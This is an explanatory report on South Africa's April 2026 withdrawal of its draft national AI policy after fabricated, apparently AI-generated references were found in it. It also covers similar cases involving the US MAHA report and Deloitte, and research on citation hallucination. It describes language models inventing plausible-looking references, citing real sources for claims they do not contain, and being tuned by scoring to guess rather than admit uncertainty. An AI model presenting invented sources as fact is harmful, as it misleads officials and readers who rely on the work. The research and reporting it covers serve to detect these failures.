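# South Africa's Withdrawn AI Policy and Other Government Documents with AI-Fabricated Citations

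## What a fabricated citation is and how it gets into an official document

On 26 April 2026 the South African government withdrew its draft national policy on artificial intelligence, sixteen days after publishing it for comment. The reference list included academic works that do not exist. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) puts them at 10% or more of the academic references. Since 2025, fabricated citations have also been found in a US government report on children's health, in reports by the consultancy Deloitte for governments in Australia and Canada, and in papers from several other public bodies.

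A fabricated citation is a reference to a work that does not exist, whether a person or an AI system made it up. In the recent cases, the suspected cause is large language models, AI systems such as the one behind ChatGPT that write text by predicting what is likely to come next. False content that such a system presents as fact is called a hallucination.

### Why the references look right

A language model learns from the millions of references in its training text which names, title words, journals and number ranges tend to occur together. When a user asks for a source and the model has no search tool, it assembles a reference from those patterns instead of looking one up.

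In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a feature for the journal Nature, Naddaf and Quill (2026) examine a reference to an article that does not exist. The reference credits J. L. Schleider, M. R. Abel and J. R. Weisz with a 2022 article on single-session mental health interventions in the Annual Review of Clinical Psychology. Schleider does publish on that subject and has co-authored work with the other two. The volume number fits the year, and the page range fits the volume. The DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers assign to an article, begins the way that journal's DOIs do but does not link to anything.

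Why does the model not leave a blank? Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer an explanation in two parts. One is statistical. Producing only true statements is in a sense harder than telling true statements from false ones, and they prove a bound that links the two:

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err_iiv is the share of statements the same model misclassifies when sorting valid statements from plausible errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures the model's miscalibration, which is usually small after the first stage of training. Spelling follows patterns, so sorting is easy and errors are rare. Birthdays follow no pattern, so sorting is hard, and each person has 364 wrong dates for one right one. The subtracted terms are therefore small, and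 the error rate stays high. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The page numbers of a little-read report are a similar kind of fact.

The other part is scoring. Most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a developer who tunes a model to do well on them is tuning it to guess. When Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, each gave a different wrong title.

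### What newer models and search tools have changed

The usual baseline for how often language models fabricate citations is a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder. According to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), they had two OpenAI models write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references by hand. They found that 55% of the references from GPT-3.5 were fabricated, compared with 18% of those from the newer GPT-4.

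Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set a different task in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked 26 models to supply it without web search. In 55.4% of responses, the title matched nothing in four bibliographic indexes. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%. Filling one particular gap is probably harder than picking any papers that suit a review, and 50 of the 69 passages had carried a fabricated citation in print, so these rates do not mean that models have got worse since GPT-4. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, but it declined to give a reference about half the time. Of the references it did give, 21.3% were fabricated.

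Models invent much less when they can search, but they still make mistakes. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three search-enabled models the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for the full reference. The models invented only 1.8% of the details, but just 50.9% of the references were right in every detail. Accuracy per detail fell from 92.7% for famous papers to 65.0% for recent ones. This was the easy version of the task, since every paper was known to exist.

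In open-ended research, models have to find the sources themselves. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the web addresses that ten models and research agents cited. Depending on the system, between 3% and 13% of the addresses were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed. The share was 10.7% for agents that write long reports and 4.8% for ordinary models with search. When three models could use a link checker to correct their own output, the share of dead links fell below 1%.

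Search has reduced the number of invented works that AI cites, but a real source with a working link may still not support the claim it is cited for, and this fault is harder to see. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), a test of 14 models as research agents, found that deeper search made their writing less factually accurate, even though the links still worked and stayed on topic. It calls this information overload. Wiki Education, which supports students who write for Wikipedia, saw something similar in articles that a detector had flagged as AI text. According to its post *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, only 7% had fake sources, but more than two-thirds cited a real source for something the source did not contain.

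### The types, and how they differ from ordinary mistakes

In The African Mirror's *South Africa's AI policy cited fake research, created by AI*, the legal scholar Nomalanga Mashinini describes two types of fabricated citation in the South African draft. Some name journals that do not exist, and others name real journals that never published the cited article. An invented article in a real journal is harder to expose than an invented journal. *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.'s MAHA report* (Tuquero, 2025) illustrates this with the US health report's reference to an article in the journal JAMA Pediatrics. A search for the title found nothing, the DOI gave an error, and the volume and issue led to a different article by different people.

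Another type credits real authors with a paper they did not write. The US report named Harold Farber, a pediatric lung specialist, as first author of an asthma study that does not exist. Farber does publish on asthma, which makes the reference convincing.

The last type attaches the wrong authors or date to a real title. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) describes a reference to a real paper on testing AI reasoning that omits two of its authors, adds someone who didn't write it, and replaces its 2024 conference with a different one in 2023. Because the work exists, this type is a borderline case of fabrication. It is very common in model output. When the models that Topaz and colleagues tested named a real paper with a working identifier, they listed the authors correctly only 51.7% of the time. Typically, they gave the correct first author but invented the co-authors.

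Ansari sorted 100 false references from papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and classed 66 as wholly invented and 27 as a mixture of real and false parts. Another four had a working identifier that led to an unrelated paper, so a reader who checked only that the link worked would have been reassured. The proportions are rough because Ansari sorted the references alone and they came from a company that sells detection software.

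Ordinary referencing errors, such as a misspelt name, a wrong year or a mistyped DOI, are much older than AI, and readers can usually still find the real work. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) uses that difference to define a hallucinated reference. It counts a reference as hallucinated only if no matching paper was found, or if the closest match differed from it on at least two key details, such as title, authors, venue or page numbers.

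### Three routes into a document

The simplest way for a fabricated citation to enter a document is during drafting, when someone has a model write a passage and keeps the references it supplies. Deloitte conceded that it had used generative AI in drafting its Australian report, according to TechCentral, and the report had passed the firm's own quality checks.

Fabricated citations can also enter a document during editing, which is less obvious because the author may have started with sound references. Naddaf and Quill note that people in a hurry may ask a model to format a reference list without realising that it has reworded titles, changed DOIs or added entries. Translation tools can introduce similar errors. ITWeb reported that Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, director-general of the department responsible for South Africa's draft policy, told Parliament that officials had used ChatGPT to edit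 it.

Officials can also copy a false reference from another source without using AI themselves. Sakai and colleagues found a non-existent conference paper listed in Google Scholar, and other authors had cited it. Jordan-Dyani also pointed to copying as a possible route. Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references* describes a Chilean document that officials had translated from Spanish and used as background, though she did not confirm that the false references came from it.

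Topaz and colleagues found that when their models fabricated a reference for a passage whose published version cited a fabricated one, the new reference was generally different, and the identifiers almost never matched. So if two documents share the same false reference word for word, the reference was probably copied from one to the other, or into both from a third, rather than invented separately.

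### What counts as evidence that AI was involved

An admission is the best evidence of how AI was used in a document, but only for the uses it covers. Deloitte admitted using AI for drafting. The South African admission covers the use of AI for editing, which leaves open whether the editing produced the false references.

The tool also leaves traces in the text. Tuquero writes that, according to The Washington Post, some web addresses in the US health report contained "oaicite", a string ChatGPT users had seen in their own output. The Decoder, describing a guide by Wikipedia editors, mentions another trace, "turn0search0", which has appeared in ChatGPT's text since February 2025. A trace like this shows that the tool handled the passage containing it, but is weaker evidence about a reference ten pages later.

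Often the only evidence of AI use is the citation itself, which has plausible authors, a fitting title and a well-formed DOI but refers to a source that does not exist. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, told Tuquero that citing nonexistent articles is a hallmark of AI. Sakai and colleagues are more cautious, arguing that a hallucinated reference does not by itself prove that an author used AI, because databases contain false entries too. They are right about a single reference, but several unrelated false references in the same list are much harder to blame on a database, although someone may have copied the whole list from elsewhere.

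### How common the fault is in academic papers

Sakai and colleagues found potentially hallucinated citations in 2.6% of 2025 papers from three language technology conferences, up from 0.3% in 2024. The figure is sometimes credited to Nature, where Naddaf and Quill cite it. Sakai and colleagues extracted some 740,000 references from 17,842 papers, picked out those that mentioned the field's own conferences or the preprint server arXiv, and compared the titles with databases. They then checked by hand the 2,950 papers with at least one suspect reference, and confirmed 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. The true numbers are probably higher, since the search mostly left out references to other kinds of source.

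In a separate analysis, Nature's reporters and the company Grounded AI took a random sample of more than 4,000 publications from 2025, spread over five large publishers and all subjects. Software ranked them by risk, and the reporters checked the 100 most suspicious. Of these, 65 cited at least one work the reporters could not find, 22 were sound and 13 were unclear. The 65 make up about 1.6% of the whole sample. If that rate held for the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 would be affected. Nobody checked the rest of the sample by hand, so this estimate is also cautious.

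In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references against large indexes and tracked the share that matched nothing. That share stayed level until ChatGPT came out in late 2022, then rose. They counted the earlier level as ordinary error and only the excess as hallucination, and estimated that there were 146,932 hallucinated citations in four archives in 2025. By August of that year, the excess was 1.91% of references on SSRN, which hosts working papers in social science and law, and at most 0.39% in the other three archives. Policy papers draw on much of the same literature as SSRN papers.

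An audit in The Lancet, also led by Topaz, gives far lower numbers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that fabricated references appeared in one in 2,828 papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Zhao and colleagues' rate for the same biomedical archive is more than ten times as high per reference. Different methods probably explain much of the gap, because the Lancet team counted only references it individually classed as fabricated. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, complained that the Lancet letter gave too little detail about the AI system behind that classification. The true rate is therefore uncertain, but all the studies that compare years show a steep rise.

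These figures are for academic papers. Zhao and colleagues expect the fault to be more common where indexing and review are weaker, which would include government reports, but they did not measure it there.

### The cases in order of date

- **May 2025:** The US "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) commission publishes its report on children's health, and a week later the news site NOTUS reveals that it cites studies that do not exist.
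- **September 2025:** Journalists report fabricated citations in an education plan for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador.
- **October 2025:** Deloitte agrees to refund part of its fee for a report on Australia's welfare system.
- **November 2025:** Journalists report fabricated citations in Deloitte's health staffing plan for Newfoundland and Labrador.
- **Late 2025:** Retraction Watch reports at least 14 fake references in a World Bank paper on obesity.
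- **April 2026:** South Africa publishes its draft AI policy on the 10th and withdraws it on the 26th.
- **2026:** Fabricated citations come to light in a South African Home Affairs white paper on immigration.

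## South Africa's draft AI policy and its withdrawal

South Africa's Department of Communications and Digital Technologies (DCDT) began work on a national AI policy in 2024. In August of that year, it completed a policy framework. It received 32 submissions on the framework and then consulted other parts of government. The minister, Solly Malatsi, published the resulting 86-page *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) for comment on 10 April 2026.

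### What the draft proposed

The draft covered both the promotion of AI and its regulation, under six "pillars": skills and infrastructure, growth and jobs, responsible governance, ethics, culture and international ties, and human control of the technology. Its most concrete proposal was a set of seven new institutions:

- **National AI Commission:** coordinates AI policy across government, industry and civil society.
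- **AI Ethics Board:** deals with bias, privacy and fairness.
- **AI Regulatory Authority:** audits AI systems and issues certificates.
- **AI Ombudsperson:** hears people who want to challenge a decision made with AI, and offers redress.
- **National AI Safety Institute:** develops safety guidelines with similar bodies abroad.
- **AI Insurance Superfund:** compensates people harmed by AI when it is hard to establish who is liable.
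- **Monitoring centre:** uses AI to track how well public services are working.

The superfund attracted the most attention. It was modelled on the Road Accident Fund, the state fund that compensates victims of road crashes. The Citizen's *SA Draft AI Policy unveils superfund and sweeping oversight framework*, written before anyone had questioned the references, called the idea unheard of and said it could make South Africa either a pioneer or a cautionary tale.

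Under the draft policy, existing regulators would have kept responsibility for their own fields and met in a new forum. Riskier AI systems would have faced stricter rules, an approach the department took from the European Union's AI Act. Industry would have received tax breaks, grants and access to shared supercomputers.

The draft left much undecided. It described four approaches to regulation, from ethics first to economy first, and recommended combining all of them. Several other choices were marked "OPTION". The proposed regulator was called an "Authority" in one section and a "Council" in the next. An explanatory note said the wording was deliberately open so that industry and outside experts could help with definitions.

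The draft was firmer on human oversight, requiring that a person be involved in critical decisions made with AI and that every institution using AI name an accountable official. The draft itself included no declaration of whether and how AI had been used to prepare it.

### What legal weight it had

Malatsi published the draft under section 85(2)(b) of the Constitution, which gives the President and Cabinet the power to develop national policy. A draft of this kind is not legally binding. *South Africa's draft national artificial intelligence policy published for public comment* (Coelho, Ramages and colleagues, 2026), a note by lawyers at the firm Bowmans, describes it as an indication of the government's approach and not as law. Fasken, another law firm, calls it an early-stage record of the government's thinking in *South Africa publishes draft national artificial intelligence policy for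 public comment* (2026). The department called the draft a "work-in-progress".

The withdrawal repealed no rules, because the policy was only a draft, and even a final version would mainly have been a basis for later regulations and possibly legislation. General laws such as the Protection of Personal Information Act (POPIA), South Africa's data protection law, still apply to AI, as they did before the draft appeared.

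The draft scheduled the final policy for the 2025/26 financial year, which had already ended on 31 March when the draft came out. Fasken expected the government to finish the policy by the end of 2026/27, with sector strategies and supporting rules from 2027/28.

### From Cabinet approval to the first complaint

Cabinet approved the draft for comment on 25 March 2026. The Government Gazette combines this decision with a special sitting on 1 April. Malatsi signed the notice on 9 April, and the Gazette published it the next day. The public had until 10 June to respond.

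Early criticism concerned the draft's substance. According to TechCentral, the technology investor Stafford Masie published an open letter warning that the government was proposing a sprawling set of regulators before it had committed any money to computing infrastructure. Polity's *Speak now or forever hold your peace* (2026) compared the draft unfavourably with the EU's detailed risk categories. It also criticised the draft for naming section 71 of POPIA, which restricts purely automated decisions about people, without working out how that narrow provision fits with their other data rights.

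The first known warning about the references came from Article One, an organisation that promotes public participation in government. In the opinion piece *AI policy debacle shows dangers of technology used without public oversight*, the organisation's director, McCrindle, recalls first writing to Malatsi to ask for a longer comment period. Days later, someone told McCrindle that a journal in the reference list did not exist. McCrindle checked the list and found six sources that seemed to be fabricated.

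When the minister's office would not commit to an extension, McCrindle wrote back about the false sources and argued that the public now needed more time to check the whole document. MyBroadband's *South Africa officially withdraws draft AI policy with fake AI sources* (2026) dates that letter to Friday 24 April. McCrindle also asked for the 32 submissions on the 2024 framework, including those from Microsoft and Huawei, to see how much companies had influenced the policy.

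The news site News24 published its investigation on Saturday 25 April, a day after Article One alerted the minister by letter. The article's web address contains the date 24 April, but Moonstone's *Draft AI policy scrapped after fake citation findings* places publication on the day after the letter, and TechCentral also dates it to the weekend. The reporters had probably started their own check before the letter, since they already had replies from three journals and the department when they published.

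### How News24 checked the references

News24's reporters went through all 67 entries in the reference list, according to *Govt's draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026). Where an entry named an academic journal, they looked for the journal and the article, and they asked several editors whether they had published the article. Johan Fourie, an economic historian at Stellenbosch University, independently looked for three of the references and concluded that they did not exist. He then ran the three through an AI tool, which did not find them either. The AI check adds little, since such a tool can also be wrong about what exists, but Fourie had already reached his conclusion without it.

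News24 published five examples:

| Title in the reference list | Credited authors | Claimed place of publication |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges and Opportunities in Regulating AI: Perspectives from South Africa | O. Babatunde and P. Mnguni | *AI Policy Journal*, 2023, volume 2, issue 3 |
| Legal Frameworks for AI in South Africa: Balancing Innovation and Accountability | A. Burman and K. Sewpersadh | *South African Journal of Philosophy*, 2022, volume 41, issue 2 |
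| Digital Rights and AI Governance in Africa: A Focus on Ethical and Legal Challenges | V. Karr and L. Smith | *Journal of African Law*, 2023, volume 67, issue 1 |
| Artificial Intelligence and Ethics in Emerging Economies: The Case of South Africa | F. Cavaliere, R. McGregor and M. Hersh | *AI & Society*, 2022, volume 37, issue 4 |
| The Impact of AI on Social Justice in South Africa | M. Smith and R. Mahomed | *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, 2021, volume 18, issue 3 |

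The Babatunde and Mnguni reference is the only one whose journal seems to be invented. News24 found no evidence that an *AI Policy Journal* exists, and it did not find the paper's title in any major journal.

The *South African Journal of Philosophy* exists, but its managing editor, Dominic Griffiths, told News24 that it had published no such article and had never published anyone with the surname Burman. He called the reference "definitely an AI hallucination", though his position as editor lets him confirm only what the journal has published, not how the reference was produced.

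News24 does not quote an editor from the *Journal of African Law*. Its reporters checked the issue named in the reference, and the article was not there. They did not find the title in another journal either.

The most cautious reply came from Karamjit Gill, editor-in-chief of *AI & Society*, who "can't locate the publication of this article" in the journal. A Google Scholar search also found nothing. Louise Simpson, managing editor of the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, went furthest, confirming that the journal had not published an article with that title, or by those authors together, in any issue. The citation therefore can't be to a real article with the wrong issue listed.

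The reference list also contains a pattern that News24 did not mention. Seven of its journal articles, including all five examples, have a title in quotation marks and neither a DOI nor a link. All but one of the other journal articles have a DOI or a link, so a proofreader could have used the format to decide which references to check first. The remaining two of the seven are credited to A. E. Etale and P. Naidoo, and to I. Fourie and A. Botha. News24 did not identify its sixth false reference, and the format alone doesn't prove that either of these two is false.

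### Six is a minimum

News24 reported at least six made-up references but said it could not establish the exact number. Some later coverage dropped the "at least". ITWeb (2026), reporting the formal withdrawal in June, wrote "as many as six", which turns a minimum into a maximum. McCrindle also counted six, but neither list is public in full, so the two lists may differ.

The six false references make up 9% of the 67 entries, but this figure understates the problem because 28 of the entries are submissions that the department received on its own framework, which nobody would expect to find in a library. The false references make up 15% of the other 39 entries. Fewer than 20 entries are journal articles, and the five published examples of false references alone make up more than a quarter of those.

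The draft's text cites none of the five false references. It has 24 footnotes, nearly all attached to definitions of terms such as machine learning. The last footnote is on page 21, and the new institutions are first described in detail on page 25. Readers therefore cannot tell which proposal, if any, the references were meant to support.

Daily Maverick's *Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy after hallucination revelations* (2026) linked the fault to three of the policy's six pillars. Its main example was a 2024 article by "Müller Schmidt" in the *European Journal of Law and Technology*, which it said the draft cited to justify the high-risk category. That article does not appear in the footnotes or reference list of the gazetted draft.

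### The department's reply and the minister's statement

Before publishing, News24 asked the department whether it had used AI to write the text or the references, and requested evidence that the articles existed. According to News24, the department addressed neither request in its reply. It said it was reviewing the list to find out how the "minor referencing discrepancies" had happened, and that the draft had gone through many versions since 2024, with research, expert input and contributions from industry. Although it was still reviewing the list, the department also said these were "technical referencing matters" that did not affect the draft's substance, integrity or policy direction.

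Malatsi first responded on the Saturday, in a post on X that did not withdraw the draft. The Citizen's *Minister Malatsi takes the heat after reports of using fake, made-up research* quotes the post, in which he had asked the director-general, the department's most senior official, to investigate and act against anyone responsible for wrongdoing.

Malatsi withdrew the draft on Sunday evening, 26 April, in a statement that contradicted the department's reply almost point by point. *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), from the government news agency SAnews, quotes him as saying that the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and had compromised the draft's "integrity and credibility". Internal questions had confirmed that the list contained fictitious sources. Malatsi said "the most plausible explanation" was that someone had included AI-generated citations without proper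 verification. He made this judgement about a day after the story broke and before the department's investigation. He also promised "consequence management", the South African public service's term for disciplinary measures, for those responsible for drafting and quality assurance. By the end of the week, two officials were on precautionary suspension.

The department's first position was reasonable on policy direction but weaker on the draft's integrity. The main proposals had visible origins in the 2024 framework, the EU's AI Act and the Road Accident Fund, and no passage cites the false articles. But the draft described its own preparation as "evidence-based", and at least six of the works in its reference list did not exist. Fourie told News24 that doubts would now extend from the error to the credibility of the entire document. The department could have answered those doubts if it had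 checked its sources, but it had only begun to review them when News24 asked.

Malatsi was more contrite in the following days. He called it "a major embarrassment", according to Semafor's *South Africa withdraws AI policy over AI-generated sources* (2026). In an interview with the public broadcaster SABC, he took responsibility for the lack of "robust oversight", according to Mzekandaba's *ANC wants Malatsi dragged to Parly over botched draft AI policy* (2026). He also conceded that the draft had gone through several institutional processes, all of which had missed the problem.

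### The formal withdrawal in June

The April statement withdrew the draft politically, but the gazette notice remained in place for almost seven more weeks. On 5 June Khumbudzo Ntshavheni, the minister in the Presidency, announced that Cabinet had approved the withdrawal so that the department could rework the policy. SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026) quotes Ntshavheni as saying that the draft had come out for comment in March, but that was when Cabinet approved the draft, not when it was published.

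The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Withdrawal of the Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) appeared in the Government Gazette on 12 June and withdrew the draft "in its entirety" from that date. Malatsi had signed the notice the day before. The original deadline for comments had passed on 10 June, so the draft had formally stayed open for its full comment period.

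MyBroadband said it was unclear why the two-paragraph notice had taken a month and a half. Malatsi probably waited for Cabinet to approve the withdrawal because Cabinet had approved the draft's publication.

### The political reaction

Malatsi belongs to the Democratic Alliance (DA), which has governed in coalition with the African National Congress (ANC) since 2024. Much of the argument was therefore between coalition partners.

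Khusela Diko, the ANC politician who chairs Parliament's communications committee, demanded that Malatsi withdraw the draft policy. Diko called for a rigorous review, "without using ChatGPT this time", and told him to stop looking for a scapegoat, "or should we say a scape-bot". Dean Macpherson, a DA minister, replied that Diko's post was "the very definition of grandstanding" (Tembo, 2026, *Minister Solly Malatsi's withdrawal of draft national AI policy*). Malatsi announced the withdrawal a day or so later.

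The ANC's study group on communications then called for Malatsi to appear before the committee, explain how the document was drafted and gazetted, and identify the officials responsible. According to ITWeb, the department replied that Malatsi had already offered to appear when the ANC made its call public.

Phumzile van Damme, a former Democratic Alliance spokesperson on communications who now advises on disinformation, called for the draft's withdrawal and rejected any suggestion that a junior official was at fault. TechCentral reports that Van Damme held both the department and the ministry responsible and compared the affair with Deloitte's refund to the Australian government.

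The uMkhonto weSizwe (MK) Party made a similar argument more angrily. It said that a national policy passes through officials, advisers, lawyers and senior managers before it reaches the minister, and that none of them had noticed the fabricated citations. It also accused Malatsi of blaming the tool instead of the people who had used it. That is a little unfair, because his statement promised action against those responsible for drafting and quality assurance. But the party's point about the reviewers is sound, and Malatsi conceded it on SABC; the draft had also been through Cabinet.

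### What outside experts made of it

Academics who work with AI were not surprised that it had produced false sources. Anné Verhoef, a philosophy professor who directs the AI Hub at North-West University, told News24 that including such sources in research showed irresponsible use, and criticised the lack of disclosure that AI had been involved. Fourie was surprised only by the apparent absence of oversight. Neither argued that government should avoid these tools, and Fourie called them powerful and already widely used.

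McCrindle commended Malatsi for acting quickly but also had objections to the draft unrelated to its references. One was that it did not address whether South African law applies to companies such as Google and Meta, which are disputing this in a case with the Information Regulator, the country's data protection authority. The draft did require foreign AI providers to meet local standards of accountability, but it did not explain how South Africa would enforce this against a company that denied being subject to its law.

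Several lawyers and commentators thought the proposals were worth saving. DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal of South Africa's Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) treats the withdrawal as an opportunity to improve the text. The firm considers a commission, an ethics board, a regulator and an ombudsperson sensible in principle, but wants much more detail on how they would monitor and enforce compliance. Its sharpest questions are about who would count as affected under the superfund, how the fund would calculate compensation, and who would pay, given already strained public finances. The firm also thought the draft treated AI mainly as something to govern and gave South African developers too little support.

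Independent on Saturday's *A development-first critique of South Africa's withdrawn AI policy* (2026) called for adding a chapter on generative AI with disclosure rules, and for compulsory assessments before public bodies deploy AI, starting with the police and the agency that pays social grants. The draft already included human rights assessments for public-sector AI, but no procedure for carrying them out.

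Some of these writers also worried about delay. *Rebuilding Trust in AI Policymaking*, by another law firm, Adams & Adams, argues that the withdrawal wasted time and public money and left organisations to rely on a patchwork of general laws. The draft was years from full implementation, so that patchwork would have remained for some time anyway, but starting again prolongs it. In *SA's AI policy needs a reboot*, Cohen sees a chance to improve the draft in public with better academic input, but worries that the embarrassment could instead leave the country with no usable AI policy.

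## The South African inquiry and the redraft

On 28 April 2026, two days after withdrawing the draft, Malatsi wrote to Diko, the chair of Parliament's communications committee. He asked to appear before the committee once his director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, had completed the investigation. On 30 April Jordan-Dyani placed two officials on precautionary suspension, which removes public servants from duty during an investigation without finding them guilty. *Two officials suspended over botched draft AI policy* (Moyo, 2026) reports that Jordan-Dyani blamed "the irresponsible use of AI tools" and promised to communicate the outcome. The department has not released the officials' names.

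The committee heard from the department on 26 May, in an online meeting that Parliament of South Africa (2026) had announced the day before. The agenda covered the withdrawal, the plan for a credible policy and the disciplinary measures. Because the investigation was still open, the officials answered some of the main questions only in part.

### What officials told MPs on 26 May

Jordan-Dyani told the committee that the two suspended officials had acknowledged using ChatGPT to edit the policy. Moonstone reports that they had not disclosed this during drafting. Separately, Jordan-Dyani said the department had been able to "locate and pinpoint" the origin of the false references. She said they came from a Chilean document that officials had translated from Spanish into English and used as background for the policy.

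Much of Jordan-Dyani's account was second-hand. Joburg ETC's *Suspended officials and fake references* quotes her as saying "it has been said" that ChatGPT was used, and "we're told" that the document was Chilean. Diko asked whether she meant that the officials had translated a document with fictitious references that then ended up in national policy. Jordan-Dyani replied that this was part of the ongoing investigation, and did not confirm that the references were already false in the source document.

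Malatsi said nobody had caught the fabricated citations because there had been no red flag at any stage about undeclared AI use or the referencing. He conceded, according to ITWeb, that "we did not individually go through the verification of each reference". In September, *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* (Whitehead, 2026) reported his blunter account of the collapse. That month, *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026) quoted him as saying that his side had been "very, very robust" in its feedback from the very first draft. Both statements can be true if the ministry commented on the policy's text but not on its reference list.

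The minister also told MPs that the department had not noticed the problem before the news reports, according to TechCabal's *South Africa delays AI policy to 2027 after citation scandal forces rethink* (2026). That is nearly right, since the only known warnings before the story ran came from outside the government, from Article One and News24 itself.

### Does the Chilean document explain the references?

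Officials plausibly had a Chilean document to hand, since ITWeb reported that the department's 2024 framework drew comparisons with the AI strategies of several countries, including Chile, Norway and Rwanda.

Four of the five false references that News24 published name South Africa in the title, and the fifth names Africa. The reference list places one of the articles in the *South African Journal of Philosophy* and another in the *Journal of African Law*. A Chilean policy document would be unlikely to cite five articles about AI in Africa, and translating the titles from Spanish would not change the country they are about. Officials can't simply have copied these references from the document unless it was about South Africa or compared South Africa with Chile.

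The mismatch could have arisen if officials asked ChatGPT to translate the Chilean text and adapt it to South Africa, and it replaced the original references with invented local ones. Jordan-Dyani's account would then be loosely true, since the references would derive from the Chilean document. But ChatGPT would have done much more than edit, and the false references would have originated in Pretoria, not Chile. The reports of the meeting do not describe how the officials translated the document.

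Alternatively, ChatGPT may have supplied the references directly, perhaps when someone asked it to expand or tidy the list, and the Chilean document may have had nothing to do with them. This explanation fits the titles and is closest to what Malatsi said. He told MPs on 12 May that generative AI "was used irresponsibly during the drafting of this policy", TechCentral reported. At the hearing two weeks later, according to iAfrica, he attributed the false references to AI hallucinations and said officials had failed to disclose their use of AI, "most importantly in the references". Jordan-Dyani had linked ChatGPT only to the editing at the same hearing, and neither of them reconciled the two accounts.

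The public evidence makes both of these routes more likely than plain copying, but it is not enough to choose between them. Checking whether the Chilean document contains the same references word for word would largely settle whether officials copied them or they were added later. The department does not appear to have published that document or given its title. Earlier versions of the draft would also help by showing when the references first appeared.

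The number of false references remained unclear. Malatsi told the committee that "at least up to a maximum of six" were hallucinations, which leaves unclear whether six was the minimum or the maximum. He was still using News24's figure a month after its story, which suggests that the department had not finished its own count or had not shared it.

### Two officials or the whole department

ITWeb reports that MPs found the presentation too brief and thought it focused on remedies instead of what had happened. They also worried that the department might be using the two suspended officials as scapegoats for its own lack of oversight. The committee repeatedly asked why none of the reviews before publication had caught the fabricated references.

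Adil Nchabeleng, an MP for the uMkhonto weSizwe Party, said there was nothing wrong in principle with relying on AI, but asked what guidelines the department had for it. Shaik Imraan Subrathie of the ANC asked whether officials had used AI at any point in developing the policy and, if so, whether a person had overseen it.

Malatsi accepted that the failure went beyond individuals. "We have both a systems challenge and equally a people challenge," he said. Staff have to disclose their use of AI, but some will not, whether deliberately or not, and the department had no checks for those cases. His emphasis had been different in April. In a radio interview just after the withdrawal, he suggested that the department relied on its contributors' professional integrity and spoke of "a feeling of being misled", according to EWN's *Malatsi says there’ll be consequences for those responsible*.

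Jordan-Dyani denied that the department was looking for scapegoats and said it did not want a punitive process. She and Malatsi agreed that the fault was using AI without disclosing it and then failing to verify the sources. They did not consider using AI to be misconduct in itself.

The MPs' worry was reasonable. The department said it would formalise its expectations about disclosure, which suggests that it had no formal rule when the officials used ChatGPT. If so, it is harder to punish them for not disclosing it, although putting nonexistent sources into a national policy would be a serious error under any rules. A declaration would have given reviewers a reason to check the reference list more closely, but someone would still have had to look up the references, and any reviewer could have done that without knowing about ChatGPT.

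Others blamed the minister. During the parliamentary debate, the MP Malebo Kobe called the affair "a profound breach of trust" and said that any minister whose signature appeared on such a document "would have long resigned", Inside Politic reported. Malatsi had signed the notice that published the draft, but he was still in the post in November.

### No published disciplinary outcome

At the May hearing, Jordan-Dyani said the investigation was in its final stages. The department had appointed an investigating officer and people to chair the disciplinary hearings, which she expected to begin within weeks. She intended to finish the process within 60 days, in line with public service requirements, and promised to update the committee.

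The 60-day period that began with the hearing expired in late July. As of early December 2026, the department does not appear to have published an outcome, so it is not publicly known whether either official was found guilty or has returned to work. Labour law gives the department good reason to withhold names while a case is open, but the department could publish what the investigation found about the references without naming anyone.

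### The expert panel

Malatsi announced an independent panel in his budget speech to Parliament on 12 May. Its chair is Benjamin Rosman, an AI researcher at the University of the Witwatersrand (Wits) in Johannesburg.

| Member | Position |
|---|---|
| Benjamin Rosman (chair) | Director of the Machine Intelligence and Neural Discovery Institute at Wits |
| Vukosi Marivate | Associate professor at the University of Pretoria and director of its African Institute for Data Science and Artificial Intelligence |
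| Alison Gillwald | Executive director of Research ICT Africa and professor at the University of Cape Town |
| Heather Irvine | Partner at the law firm Bowmans |
| Tshepo Feela | Commissioner at the National Planning Commission |
| Jabu Mtsweni | Leads cybersecurity work at the Council for Scientific and Industrial Research |
| Lufuno Tshikalange | Advocate at Tshikosi Attorneys |

The panel has seven members. *Government sets target for ‘revised’ AI policy* (Mzekandaba, 2026) lists Rosman and six others, and Reuters' *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal* (2026) also gives seven. ITWeb's report of the hearing mentions six, probably because it left out the chair.

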